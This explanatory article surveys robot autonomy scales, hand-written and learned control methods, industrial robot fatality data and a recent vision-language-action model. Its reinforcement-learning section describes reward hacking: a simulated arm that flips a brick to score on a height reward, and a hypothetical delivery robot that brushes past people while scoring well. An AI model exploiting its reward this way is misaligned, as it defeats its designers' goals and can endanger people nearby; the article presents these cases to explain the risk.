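# Increasing autonomy in robot control, and the risks it brings

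## What it means for a robot to act autonomously

A robot is a machine that uses sensors to detect its surroundings, motors to act on them, and a computer to connect the two. For decades most robots stood in factories and repeated motions that an engineer had set in advance. Today robots also move goods around warehouses, vacuum floors, drive cars on public roads and inspect bridges from the air, with nobody steering them for long stretches. Engineers call this autonomy. A machine that needs no pilot can work where people can't go, for longer, and often for less money. But it also makes decisions that a person used to make, and some of those decisions can injure people.

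### Sensing, deciding, acting

Almost all robots run a loop in which sensors take readings, a computer works out what to do, motors carry it out, and the sensors take new readings because the movement has changed the situation. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) similarly divides an autonomous system into units for sensing and perception, control and decision-making, and execution. In a small drone, the fastest loop runs hundreds of times a second. A gyroscope measures the tilt, the controller (the part of a robot that turns sensor readings and goals into motor commands) calculates a correction, and the propellers speed up or slow down. A slower outer loop sets where the drone goes next.

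In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. A drone pilot, for example, watches video and chooses every move, though the drone still sets the speed of each propeller. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine selects and carries out actions without human input, for a stated task and setting. To judge how autonomous a robot is, one can ask which decisions in its control loop a person no longer makes. The definition includes the task and setting because the answer depends on them. A robot vacuum cleaner may need no help in an empty living room but a good deal in one full of cables.

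Researchers often use the word "autonomy" loosely. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers that mention autonomy and found that 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", with no stated or implied meaning. Another 235 defined the term or implied a definition, and 178 of those used it to mean how little a human operator does while the robot runs.

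Autonomy is easy to confuse with automation. A machine automates a job when it does what a person used to do, whether or not it has any choices to make. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) grades machines from 0 to 5 and gives a 0 to a factory arm that has no sensors and repeats a fixed sequence of motions, even when a part is missing. The arm works without human help, but it is not autonomous because an engineer decided in advance everything it does.

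Autonomy is also distinct from capability, meaning how well a machine performs a task, and from intelligence, which Mirsky, borrowing from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, defines as the quality that lets an entity function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. Neither determines how much a machine does alone. A surgical robot could stitch better than most surgeons and still wait for a surgeon's approval before each stitch, while a thermostat runs a boiler unattended all winter with no foresight. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) separate the concepts in the same way for software, treating autonomy as one of five dimensions of an AI agent, alongside its interaction with its environment, its learning, its pursuit of goals and its consistency over time.

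### The main scales

The best-known scale of autonomy came out of work on underwater machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the job changes as a computer takes over more of it. Their scale has ten levels, which divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. Across levels 2 to 4 the computer goes from offering options to recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and reports to the person afterwards, either always (7), on request (8), or only when its program determines that it should (9). At level 10 the computer decides everything, including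 whether to act at all.

This scale treats "the decision" as one thing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine gets four grades instead of one. They also argued that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them, and can give the operator new coordination work. They therefore judged a design first by its effect on human performance, and then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

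The scale most people have come across is J3016, which the engineering body SAE International publishes for cars. The wording below follows the September 2026 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), as a standards reseller lists it.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
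| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Need not drive to keep the risk down |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions in which humans can drive | Need not drive |

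The 2021 edition of the same *Taxonomy* used the names conditional (Level 3), high (Level 4) and full (Level 5) driving automation, which are still common. The "defined conditions" are the system's operating domain, meaning the places and conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain motorways in daylight and dry weather.

Two of SAE's rules are useful well beyond cars. First, a level applies to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so the same car can drive at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. Second, a feature's design determines the roles of the person and the system, regardless of what the person does. SAE still considers someone the driver if they stop watching the road while using adaptive cruise control.

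### In, on and out of the loop

A coarser set of terms describes only the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the machine takes it. Nahavandi's example is the Patriot antimissile system, which can select a target using human-written rules but does not fire until an operator confirms. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, searches for threats, evaluates them, tracks them and fires, but its supervisor has an abort button. With a human out of the loop, no one approves the machine's actions or watches with the means to intervene.

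These labels match the ten levels fairly well. At level 5 a person is in the loop, at level 6 a person is on the loop, and at the top of the scale the person is out of the loop. But Nahavandi notes that a machine with a human on the loop becomes fully autonomous whenever the supervisor lets it run, so the same robot with the same abort button can count as supervised or unsupervised depending on what the supervisor does. It also helps to state which decision the label refers to, since a person may be in the loop for the choice of route and out of it for every movement along the way.

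### One drone, graded three times

A drone that photographs a bridge to look for cracks could be built in three versions. A pilot flies the first remotely. The second follows a list of positions, called waypoints, that an engineer entered before take-off. The third gets only the instruction to inspect the bridge, and its software chooses the route. The table grades each version on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues.

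| Function | Teleoperated | Following waypoints | Choosing its own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: the pilot points the camera | High: the camera fires at each waypoint | High: the software selects what to photograph |
| Analysing it | Low: the pilot studies the video | Low: an engineer studies the pictures after landing | High: the software marks possible cracks and maps obstacles |
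| Choosing an action | Low: the pilot picks every move | Low: the engineer picked the route beforehand | High: the software picks the next viewpoint and the path to it |
| Acting | Medium: the autopilot keeps the drone level and follows the joystick | High: the autopilot flies the whole route | High: the autopilot flies the whole route |

The share of a flight that passes without human input is too crude to serve as a single measure of a drone's autonomy. It is roughly zero for the first version and 100% for both the waypoint drone and the route-choosing drone, although the waypoint drone chooses nothing. If a crane has moved in beside the bridge since the engineer planned the flight, the waypoint drone will fly into it, because it analyses nothing on the way. The route-choosing drone will probably go around the crane, but it may also mistake a thin cable for empty air in a spot that no engineer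 considered.

Adding up the grades works no better. If low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, the waypoint drone scores 4 out of 8. The teleoperated drone also scores 4 if it gets a camera that keeps the bridge in frame by itself (medium) and a program that marks cracks on the pilot's screen (high). Yet the typical accident of the waypoint drone is a collision, while the typical failure of the improved teleoperated drone is a crack that the program missed and the pilot therefore didn't look for.

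Kim and colleagues attribute part of the confusion about autonomy to the assumption that human and robot involvement must add up to a fixed total, so that 90% human means 10% robot. They treat the two as separate dimensions. A teleoperated robot has an involved operator and contributes little, whereas in a drone swarm the operator and the drones can both be heavily involved. They also cite one study in which more autonomy made people trust a robot more and another in which it made them trust it less. They suggest that both could be right because the studies seem to have measured different aspects of autonomy, the first the absence of human intervention and the second the robot's cognitive abilities.

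### What a level mixes together

The main criticism of these scales is that one number combines the difficulty of the task, the variety of the setting, and the machine's independence from people. In SAE's levels, which of these changes depends on the step. From Level 1 to Level 2, the system takes on more of the task by steering and controlling speed at once, while the driver still supervises. From Level 2 to Level 3, the driver no longer has to supervise continually. From Level 4 to Level 5, the person's role hardly changes, but the system can operate in a wider range of conditions. Systems at the same level can also differ greatly. A shuttle on one quiet campus and a taxi across a large city can both be Level 4, though they are unlikely to be equally difficult or risky.

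Kim and colleagues offer the robot vacuum cleaner as an example of full operational autonomy, because it cleans its assigned area with no operator. Mirsky puts a robot vacuum at level 2 out of 5, because it needs human input to get round new obstacles or to resume after a pause. They don't really disagree about the facts. Their ratings differ because only Mirsky's takes into account the times when cleaning doesn't go to plan.

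Research on software agents offers a reply to the criticism. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that the developer can choose this separately from the agent's capability and setting. They hold the model, tools, environment and request constant and vary only the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction but cannot take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

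The same idea applies to the bridge example. If the drone has the route-choosing software but must hover before each leg until a pilot confirms, it loses autonomy but no capability. Conversely, Feng and colleagues point out that a fairly weak agent can act alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Once autonomy is a design choice, a developer has to justify it, and an outside body could cap it, for instance through the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

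I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶a̶ ̶good reply, but the separation is not complete.

Designers can always give a machine less autonomy than its abilities allow, but if they give it more, it fails at the job. Capability also affects the grade an agent gets in the test that Feng and colleagues suggest, which measures the least user involvement with which the agent still reaches a set success rate. A better agent will need less help and so get a higher grade. Even so, designers don't have to remove the person when a machine becomes more capable.

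### Hazard, probability and severity

None of these scales measures danger, and SAE states outright that its taxonomy is not a safety standard. Danger needs its own terms. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a spinning propeller above a footpath. Probability is how likely the harm is over a given time or number of uses, and severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines the last two. For a machine in regular use, a simple version is:

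expected harm per year = hours of operation × probability of a harmful event per hour × average severity

More autonomy can remove some hazards and add others. A drone that inspects a bridge spares a worker the climb and the risk of a fall, but a drone that picks its own route can enter places that nobody checked beforehand. Similarly, Feng and colleagues note that a software agent that holds its user's passwords so it can work with fewer interruptions gives attackers more to target.

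Autonomy may well lower the probability of a collision per hour, since software doesn't get tired or distracted, though it makes perception errors that a pilot would not. But the number of collisions also depends on how many hours the drones fly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teleoperated drone hits something once in 1,000 hours and flies 500 hours a year, which works out to one collision every two years. Suppose the autonomous version hits something only once in 4,000 hours, but the owner no longer needs a pilot for each drone and runs a fleet for a total of 10,000 hours a year. A collision is then a quarter as likely in each hour of flight, but there are two and a half collisions a year, five times as many as before.

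The severity of an accident depends largely on what happens after the first mistake. A pilot whose drone clips a railing can land it at once, while an unsupervised drone may fly on with a damaged propeller until it comes down on the road below. Autonomy can also make accidents less severe if it lets the owner close the bridge and fly with nobody underneath.

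## Control written by hand: feedback, reflexes and planning

For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote every rule in a robot's controller themselves. Even robots that run on learned policies (trained networks that map what a robot observes to what it does next) usually still use hand-written control loops to drive the motors. A big safety advantage of hand-written control is that after an accident an engineer can usually trace the robot's motion to a particular rule, although finding the dangerous rule beforehand is much harder.

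### Feedback

The innermost loop takes in a target and a sensor reading, and puts out a motor command. Engineers most often write it as a PID controller, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the command and e is the error, the target minus the measured value. The integral adds up the error over time, and de/dt is how fast the error is changing. The engineer picks the numbers Kp, Ki and Kd to set how much each term counts.

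Suppose a wheeled robot should drive at 1 m/s, and its motor, once it has settled, runs at exactly the speed in the command. With only the proportional term and Kp = 4, the command is 4 × (1 − v), where v is the measured speed. The robot settles where the command equals the speed:

v = 4 × (1 − v), so v = 0.8 m/s

With the proportional term alone, the robot can't settle at 1 m/s, because the error and the command would both be zero there and the motor would slow down. A larger Kp shrinks the gap (Kp = 9 gives 0.9 m/s), but only the integral term closes it. At 0.8 m/s, the error of 0.2 keeps adding to the integral, so the command keeps rising and the robot speeds up. The integral stops growing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies the whole 1 m/s command.

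Delay stops engineers from simply choosing a huge Kp. Sensors take time to measure and computers take time to calculate, so the controller always works from an old speed reading. While the robot accelerates, the reading is lower than the true speed, so the command stays too high and the robot overshoots. Once the robot begins to slow, the reading is too high, and the controller brakes for too long. For example, if the same robot has Kp = 4 and a motor that covers about 63% of the way to a new speed in one second, the swings die away when the readings are less than about 0.47 seconds old. With older readings, each swing is bigger than the last until the motor reaches its limits. The derivative term can reduce the swings by easing off the command while the error is shrinking quickly, but it also amplifies sensor noise.

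Feedback typically fails because it corrects an error without any information about the cause. Say the robot's wheel catches on a kerb for ten seconds, with Ki = 0.5. The error is 1 the whole time, so the integral term climbs to 5, the proportional term adds 4, and the controller commands 9 m/s. When the wheel comes free, the robot lurches forward as fast as its motor allows. Engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it by capping the integral. But the controller still has no information about the cause of the error, so a loop that holds an arm on its path will push harder against whatever blocks it, whether that is a stiff joint or a person.

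### Planning

A feedback loop can hold a speed or position, but something else has to choose the target. Between 1966 and 1972, a team at the Stanford Research Institute in California built Shakey, a wheeled robot that worked out its own sequence of moves. It could find routes and rearrange simple objects, according to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984).

*Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes how the robot sensed, modelled, planned and then acted. Software turned readings of the room from a television camera and a laser rangefinder into a model. The model combined a grid map with a list of logical statements, such as "this box is in room 2" or "this door is open". A planning program called STRIPS used the model and a goal to produce a sequence of preprogrammed actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). Another program, PLANEX, then carried out the plan and checked its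 progress.

STRIPS needed a rule for each action, stating what must be true beforehand, what stops being true and what becomes true. To move block A from block C onto block B, for instance, A must be on C, and both A and B must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them. Afterwards A is no longer on C and B is no longer clear, but A is on B and C is clear. STRIPS compared the goal with the current state, looked for actions that would reduce the difference, and put them in sequence.

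This was slow, partly because the number of possible plans grows so fast with each added step. If a robot has ten actions available at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans, and even a program that skips most of them has many left to check. The computers were also far less powerful than modern ones. Feigenbaum recalls that the largest machine its maker could have sold the team in 1966 did 250,000 additions a second. He doubts that Shakey travelled even one kilometre in its working life.

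Shakey worked in only half a dozen rooms, and its model was good enough there because the team had designed the rooms to suit it. They painted the blocks so the camera could pick out their edges, and fitted dark baseboards that the software used to correct its estimate of the robot's position.

Planning typically fails because the robot's model of the world is outdated. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways this happens. The world may change while the computer is still planning, so the plan is wrong before the robot moves. Or one step may turn out differently from what the plan assumed, and the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong situation. Gat mentions the "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to hit its emergency stop after it takes a wrong turn.

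Gat's complaint about robots that follow a plan blindly is a bit unfair to Shakey. PLANEX could detect that a step had gone wrong and replan from there, reusing what it could of the old plan. The lower-level actions were persistent too. To get through a door, the software went down a list of conditions and acted on the first that held: drive through if in front of an open door, line up if merely near it, take a picture if the door's state was unknown, and so on. Then it started again at the top of the list. But none of this helps with a change that the sensors don't detect, and the world can change again during replanning.

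### Reflexes

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the opposite approach. He argued that a robot should look at the world again instead of building a model of it. As he wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), "the world is its own best model".

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's control system from complete behaviours. Engineers write and debug the simplest behaviour first, then add another layer on top without altering the first. The new layer can read data from the layer below and replace some of its commands. If the new layer produces nothing in time, the older layer's command goes through. Brooks's first such robot, Allen, had three layers.

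| Layer | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Distances from twelve sonars | A move away from nearby objects, or a halt if one is straight ahead | Hits something that moves too fast or that the sonar misses |
| Wander | A new random heading every ten seconds or so, and the sonar distances | A heading that bends around obstacles | Overshoots into spots where the avoid layer drives it back out |
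| Explore | The most distant open spot on sonar, and the distance the wheels have rolled | A heading towards that spot, in place of the random one | Picks a spot behind a wall, or stops in the wrong place after the wheels slip |

Allen's avoid layer treated every object as the source of a repulsive force that falls with the square of the distance, so an object 1 metre away repelled the robot four times as strongly as one 2 metres away. The software added up the forces and moved the robot in the resulting direction. With only this layer, Allen sat in an open space until somebody approached, then scurried away. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

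The robot ran on its own for several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything. That is impressive for so few rules, but it is a weak test of safety, since Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". When a sonar error led the explore layer to choose a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out and the robot stopped. Another module then detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal, so nobody had to write a separate rule for goals behind walls.

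Reflexive control fails when the sensors fail. For example, a sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and return no echo, so the robot doesn't detect the wall. Gat points out that a robot would do better to remember that there was a wall a moment ago, but a purely reflexive robot has no such memory and may drive into it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the layers are independent. Brooks claimed that engineers would never need to change a working layer. Gat quotes a critique by Hartley, who found that upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so that even small changes at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller. Both claims can be true, because adding a layer leaves the old code alone but changes when that code controls the motors. The results with harder tasks support Hartley's critique. Herbert, a later robot that fetched soda cans from offices, was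 the most capable machine built this way, but Gat found no record that it completed the whole task without a flaw.

### A planner on top of fast reflexes

Around 1990, at least three research groups independently reached much the same compromise. Gat's version has a controller that runs fast feedback loops, a deliberator that makes plans, and a sequencer between them that selects the next loop to run. He sorts programs into these layers by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, so it has little that can go out of date. The sequencer stores what has happened so far, and the deliberator stores predictions. The deliberator can plan slowly because the controller keeps the robot from hitting walls in the meantime.

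The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been developing a more elaborate hierarchy, the Real-time Control System, since the mid-1970s. Each level receives a command from the level above and information from the sensors, then sends simpler commands to the level below. The factory version of the early 1980s was designed with eight levels, from the whole facility down through workstations and single tasks to the servo loops that drive each motor, and NIST built the lowest six. A command selects a table of rules, and the rule that fits the current situation determines the next subcommand. The higher level chooses a behaviour in advance, rather than overriding one that is already running as in Brooks's design. Later versions added a shared model of the world and a component that estimates the costs, benefits and risks of a plan.

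NIST's method also works backwards from each rule to the sensors it needs. For example, a rule for overtaking on a two-lane road might require the oncoming lane to be clear. If overtaking takes 8 seconds and both the robot car and an oncoming car drive at 25 m/s, the gap between them closes at 50 m/s, so the sensors have to detect a car 400 metres away. If their range is only 300 metres, the rule is dangerous even if it is carefully written.

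Hybrids typically fail when a lower level goes wrong without reporting it. If a gripper drops a part but its controller still reports a successful grasp, every level above will continue with a plan that makes sense only if the robot is holding the part. Gat recommends accepting that the controller will sometimes fail and designing it to always detect the failure. This is good advice, but a controller with faulty sensors may not be able to detect its own failures.

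### What engineers can check in advance

Engineers can verify a good deal about the separate parts. For a given motor and delay, they can calculate whether a feedback loop will settle, as with the 0.47 seconds above. Brooks's modules were small machines with at most sixteen internal states each, few enough for a person to go through by hand. And Shakey's team proved a strong result about A*, the route-finding method they invented. A* ranks each point on a map by

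f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting to point n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. As long as the estimate is never too high, A* always finds the cheapest route on the map. Whether the map matches the building is a separate question, and no theorem about A* answers it.

The whole robot is much harder to check because its rules interact. If a controller's behaviour depends on 20 true-or-false conditions, such as whether a gate is closed, a battery is low or a part is in the gripper, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing each one for a minute on the real robot would take about two years without a break. With ten more conditions, there are over a billion combinations.

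A computer can quickly run through a million combinations of rules, and engineers can check one important property across all of them, such as that the arm never moves while the gate is open. But this covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. The order and timing of events also matter, and messages between modules in Brooks's robots often got lost, so two runs that start the same way can go differently. Gat grants that, in certain restricted settings, clever encoding can make it feasible to work out the right action for every possible state ahead of time. He objects that a robot often can't tell which state it is in, particularly when something unexpected has happened.

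That objection applies to every check of this sort. In the program, "the gate is closed" describes the state of a switch on the gate. If the switch has jammed, the program can follow its verified rules perfectly and still swing the arm at someone who has walked in.

### Deaths involving industrial robots

The best record of what happens when people work near these machines comes from factories. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and confirmed 41 deaths over the 26 years. In 34 of them the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 of the 41 a robot moving under its own power struck the person.

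At least 24 of the 41 people were involved in maintenance. The records describe the work of 17 of them, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. So the robot had mostly taken over the routine job, and the person came close when that job was interrupted. These numbers are minimums, because many of the earlier records contain little detail.

The machines generally had no means of detecting a person. *Working safely with robot workers* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2016) describes most industrial robots as "unaware of their surroundings". In the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found the body. In another case that Layne describes, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and the robot's platform moved and struck the victim. The sensor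 could detect only a change in the light, so the system could not distinguish a worker from the event that was meant to start the machine.

Experience did not reliably protect operators. In July 1984 a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator against a safety pole. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that the operator had 15 years' experience and that many considered the operator among the best at the plant with its two robots. According to Layne, the operator had entered the robot's cell without shutting off the power.

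The count of 41 deaths is uncertain. *Robot safety works both ways*, in Business Insurance, reported an earlier figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015 from the federal institute where Layne works, about 50% more over a shorter period. The two counts probably included different things as robot deaths, since the census has no separate code for robots. Layne removed cases where the robot mentioned in the records had played no part, and thinks 41 is likely too low because the keywords will have missed some deaths.

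Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each five-year period from 1998 on, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Each robot may have become less deadly, but worldwide installations are a poor guide to how many hours American workers spent within reach of a robot.

More recent US figures cover injuries rather than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mainly severing fingers and breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

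Most of the robots in Layne's study seem to have been traditional factory machines with very little autonomy. They killed people by continuing a motion that an engineer had set in advance. For such machines, Layne advises keeping people out of the fenced area, and cutting and locking off the power before anyone enters for a repair. This works because the danger stays in one place. But seven of the 41 deaths involved mobile robots, and in one case a laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Without a fence, a robot's own sensors and software have to detect people.

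## Control learned from data

Hand-written rules suit jobs that an engineer can describe step by step. An engineer can't describe shirt folding this way, because cloth crumples in countless ways and each calls for a slightly different grip. But people can fold shirts and recognise a well-folded one, so in learned control, engineers supply examples of the task or a reward that scores the result. Instead of following hand-written rules, the robot is controlled by a neural network, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until the network's outputs match the examples or earn a high score.

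### Copying demonstrations

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, usually by teleoperation, while a computer records pairs of observations and actions. The observation might be the camera images and joint positions at one moment, and the action is the movement that the person commanded next. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a policy π to reproduce those actions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the objective as:

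maximise Σ log π(a | o)

Here o is an observation, a is the action the person took next, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The sum runs over all recorded pairs. Because of the logarithm, the loss is large if the policy gives a near-zero probability to something the person did.

This formula doesn't measure whether the shirt ends up folded. It also covers only the situations in the recordings, but a robot's actions determine what its cameras record next. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of where a person would have put it. The cloth bunches up in a way that appears in no recording, so the robot's next action is less reliable, and a bad one takes it further from anything in its training data. This difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own actions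 cause it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely wrong). Then, compared with the expert:

expected extra cost ≤ εT²

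With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. So a policy that matches the expert 99.9% of the time on the recordings can still go wrong on an average of 10 steps out of 100. For example, an average error of 0.001 over 100 steps could consist of a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and none afterwards. If the robot never recovers from that mistake, one run in ten is wrong for all 100 steps. If each mistake affected only a single step, the average would be εT, or 0.1 steps.

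*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that gets close to the smaller number. First the policy trains on ordinary demonstrations. Then the policy runs the machine, mistakes included, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the machine reached. These corrections are added to the training data, the policy trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats.

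In the smaller bound, however, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, which may well be higher than the rate on the expert's recordings. The full expression is uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a car that drifts towards the kerb, u is small because the expert steers back. But if a robot drops a glass, every remaining step is a failure no matter who takes over, so u can be as large as T and the advantage over the larger bound disappears.

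Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no damage. Collecting the same corrections on a real robot means letting a half-trained policy move a heavy arm.

### Drift in continuous motion

Counting wrong actions makes sense for a game with a few buttons, but a robot's command is usually a continuous number, such as an angle, and the policy will almost never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system with a smooth, predictable expert. For example, if a deviation grows by 5% per step, 1 millimetre becomes about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

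Simchowitz and colleagues designed the systems in their proof to be difficult. In a simulation of one, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy, because the system was stable until a policy started to correct it. Folding shirts is probably easier, but the result still means that εT² is not an upper bound for real robots. They also show that if the system itself is unstable, in some cases no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error.

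One remedy is to collect demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations. If the range is wide enough, plain behavioural cloning works in their analysis. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests widening the range by adding random noise to the expert's actions, so that the recordings include small errors and how the expert recovers from them. According to its theory, this makes DAgger's repeated rounds of correction unnecessary.

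Another remedy is for the policy to predict a chunk of future actions and carry out several before it uses a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues report that virtually all leading robot policies now do this, following two influential designs from 2023, even though the robot ignores its cameras between observations.

Engineers adopted chunking almost everywhere before anyone had a well-tested explanation for it, and researchers still disagree about why it works. Both theoretical papers attribute its success to keeping small errors from compounding. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking does this, but found that policies can often avoid compounding errors without it. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, policies that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunked ones or better. The human's action was easiest to predict from what the cameras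 had recorded ten steps earlier, which fits with people reacting after a delay. In other settings the old observations weren't enough, and the team attributes chunking's remaining benefit to an effect like averaging several policies.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, a reward function scores what happens, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The usual objective is:

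maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. This lets a policy find movements that no person demonstrated. It also trains the policy in the situations that its own actions lead to, which removes much of the drift problem.

Learning by trial and error takes a huge number of attempts, many of them clumsy. Ten million attempts of ten seconds each would take one robot over three years. A thousand simulated robots could finish them in 28 hours without breaking anything, so engineers often train the policy in simulation and then transfer it to hardware.

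Transfer from simulation to a real robot often goes wrong because the simulator leaves something out. On a real robot, joint friction varies with temperature, grippers wear, and sensor readings arrive late. A policy trained with instant readings may swing back and forth on a real motor, just as a hand-written feedback loop does when its readings are too old. Engineers commonly vary the friction, weights and delays at random during training, hoping the real robot will behave like one of the variations, but this helps only with the properties they thought to vary.

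A badly specified reward is a separate danger that a better simulator does not fix. In 2017 Popov and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, which rises when the arm lifts the brick. Instead of lifting the brick, the arm flipped it over, which put the underside about one brick's height above the table, roughly where it would be if the brick were stacked on the blue one.

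The reward measured a stand-in for the goal, and the policy learned an easier way to raise the stand-in. Anyone watching this case could tell at once that something was wrong. Other cases can be harder to spot, because a policy that exploits its reward can move smoothly, whereas imitation errors tend to look clumsy. Such a policy can also earn top scores, so the scores don't reveal the problem. For instance, if a delivery robot's reward counts only speed and completed deliveries, a policy that passes people at a distance of two centimetres will still score very well.

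### From camera images to motion

The most general learned controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the US company Physical Intelligence built for two-armed robots in homes and workshops. The model has about 5 billion parameters and works with two other learned models and a small hand-written controller.

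| Part | Input | Output | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | Images, the task and earlier subtasks | The next subtask in words | As the task progresses |
| World model | Current images and the subtask | Pictures of the scene a few seconds ahead | Every 4 seconds, or when the subtask changes |
| Backbone, 4 billion parameters | Images, text and joint positions | Internal features of the scene and task | Once per chunk |
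| Action expert, 860 million parameters | The backbone's features | A chunk of 50 actions | Once per chunk |
| Hand-written controller | Target joint positions | Motor commands | Throughout the motion |

If someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen, the high-level policy outputs a subtask, such as "open the fridge door". The subtask does not specify how to grip the handle, so the world model, an adapted image generator with 14 billion parameters, generates images of what each camera should show once the door is open. Ai and colleagues call these subgoal images.

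The backbone started out as Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text, so it already had general information about objects such as fridges. It processes images from up to four cameras, including up to six earlier frames from each, along with the subgoal images, the text and the positions of the robot's joints.

The action expert uses the backbone's features to produce the motion. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them over five rounds into a plausible sequence of 50 actions, called a chunk. Most of the robots carry out 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second, but the robot executes only the first 15 or 25 actions before a new chunk replaces the rest. The hand-written controller that drives the joints is a PID loop without the integral term.

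A new chunk takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute, depending on the inputs, so the team simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training. The subgoal images take 1.25 seconds, even on four high-end processors. The robot keeps moving while it waits for a new image, so it can act on one that no longer matches the scene. Outdated plans are an old problem, but each chunk is computed using fresh camera images, which should limit the resulting errors.

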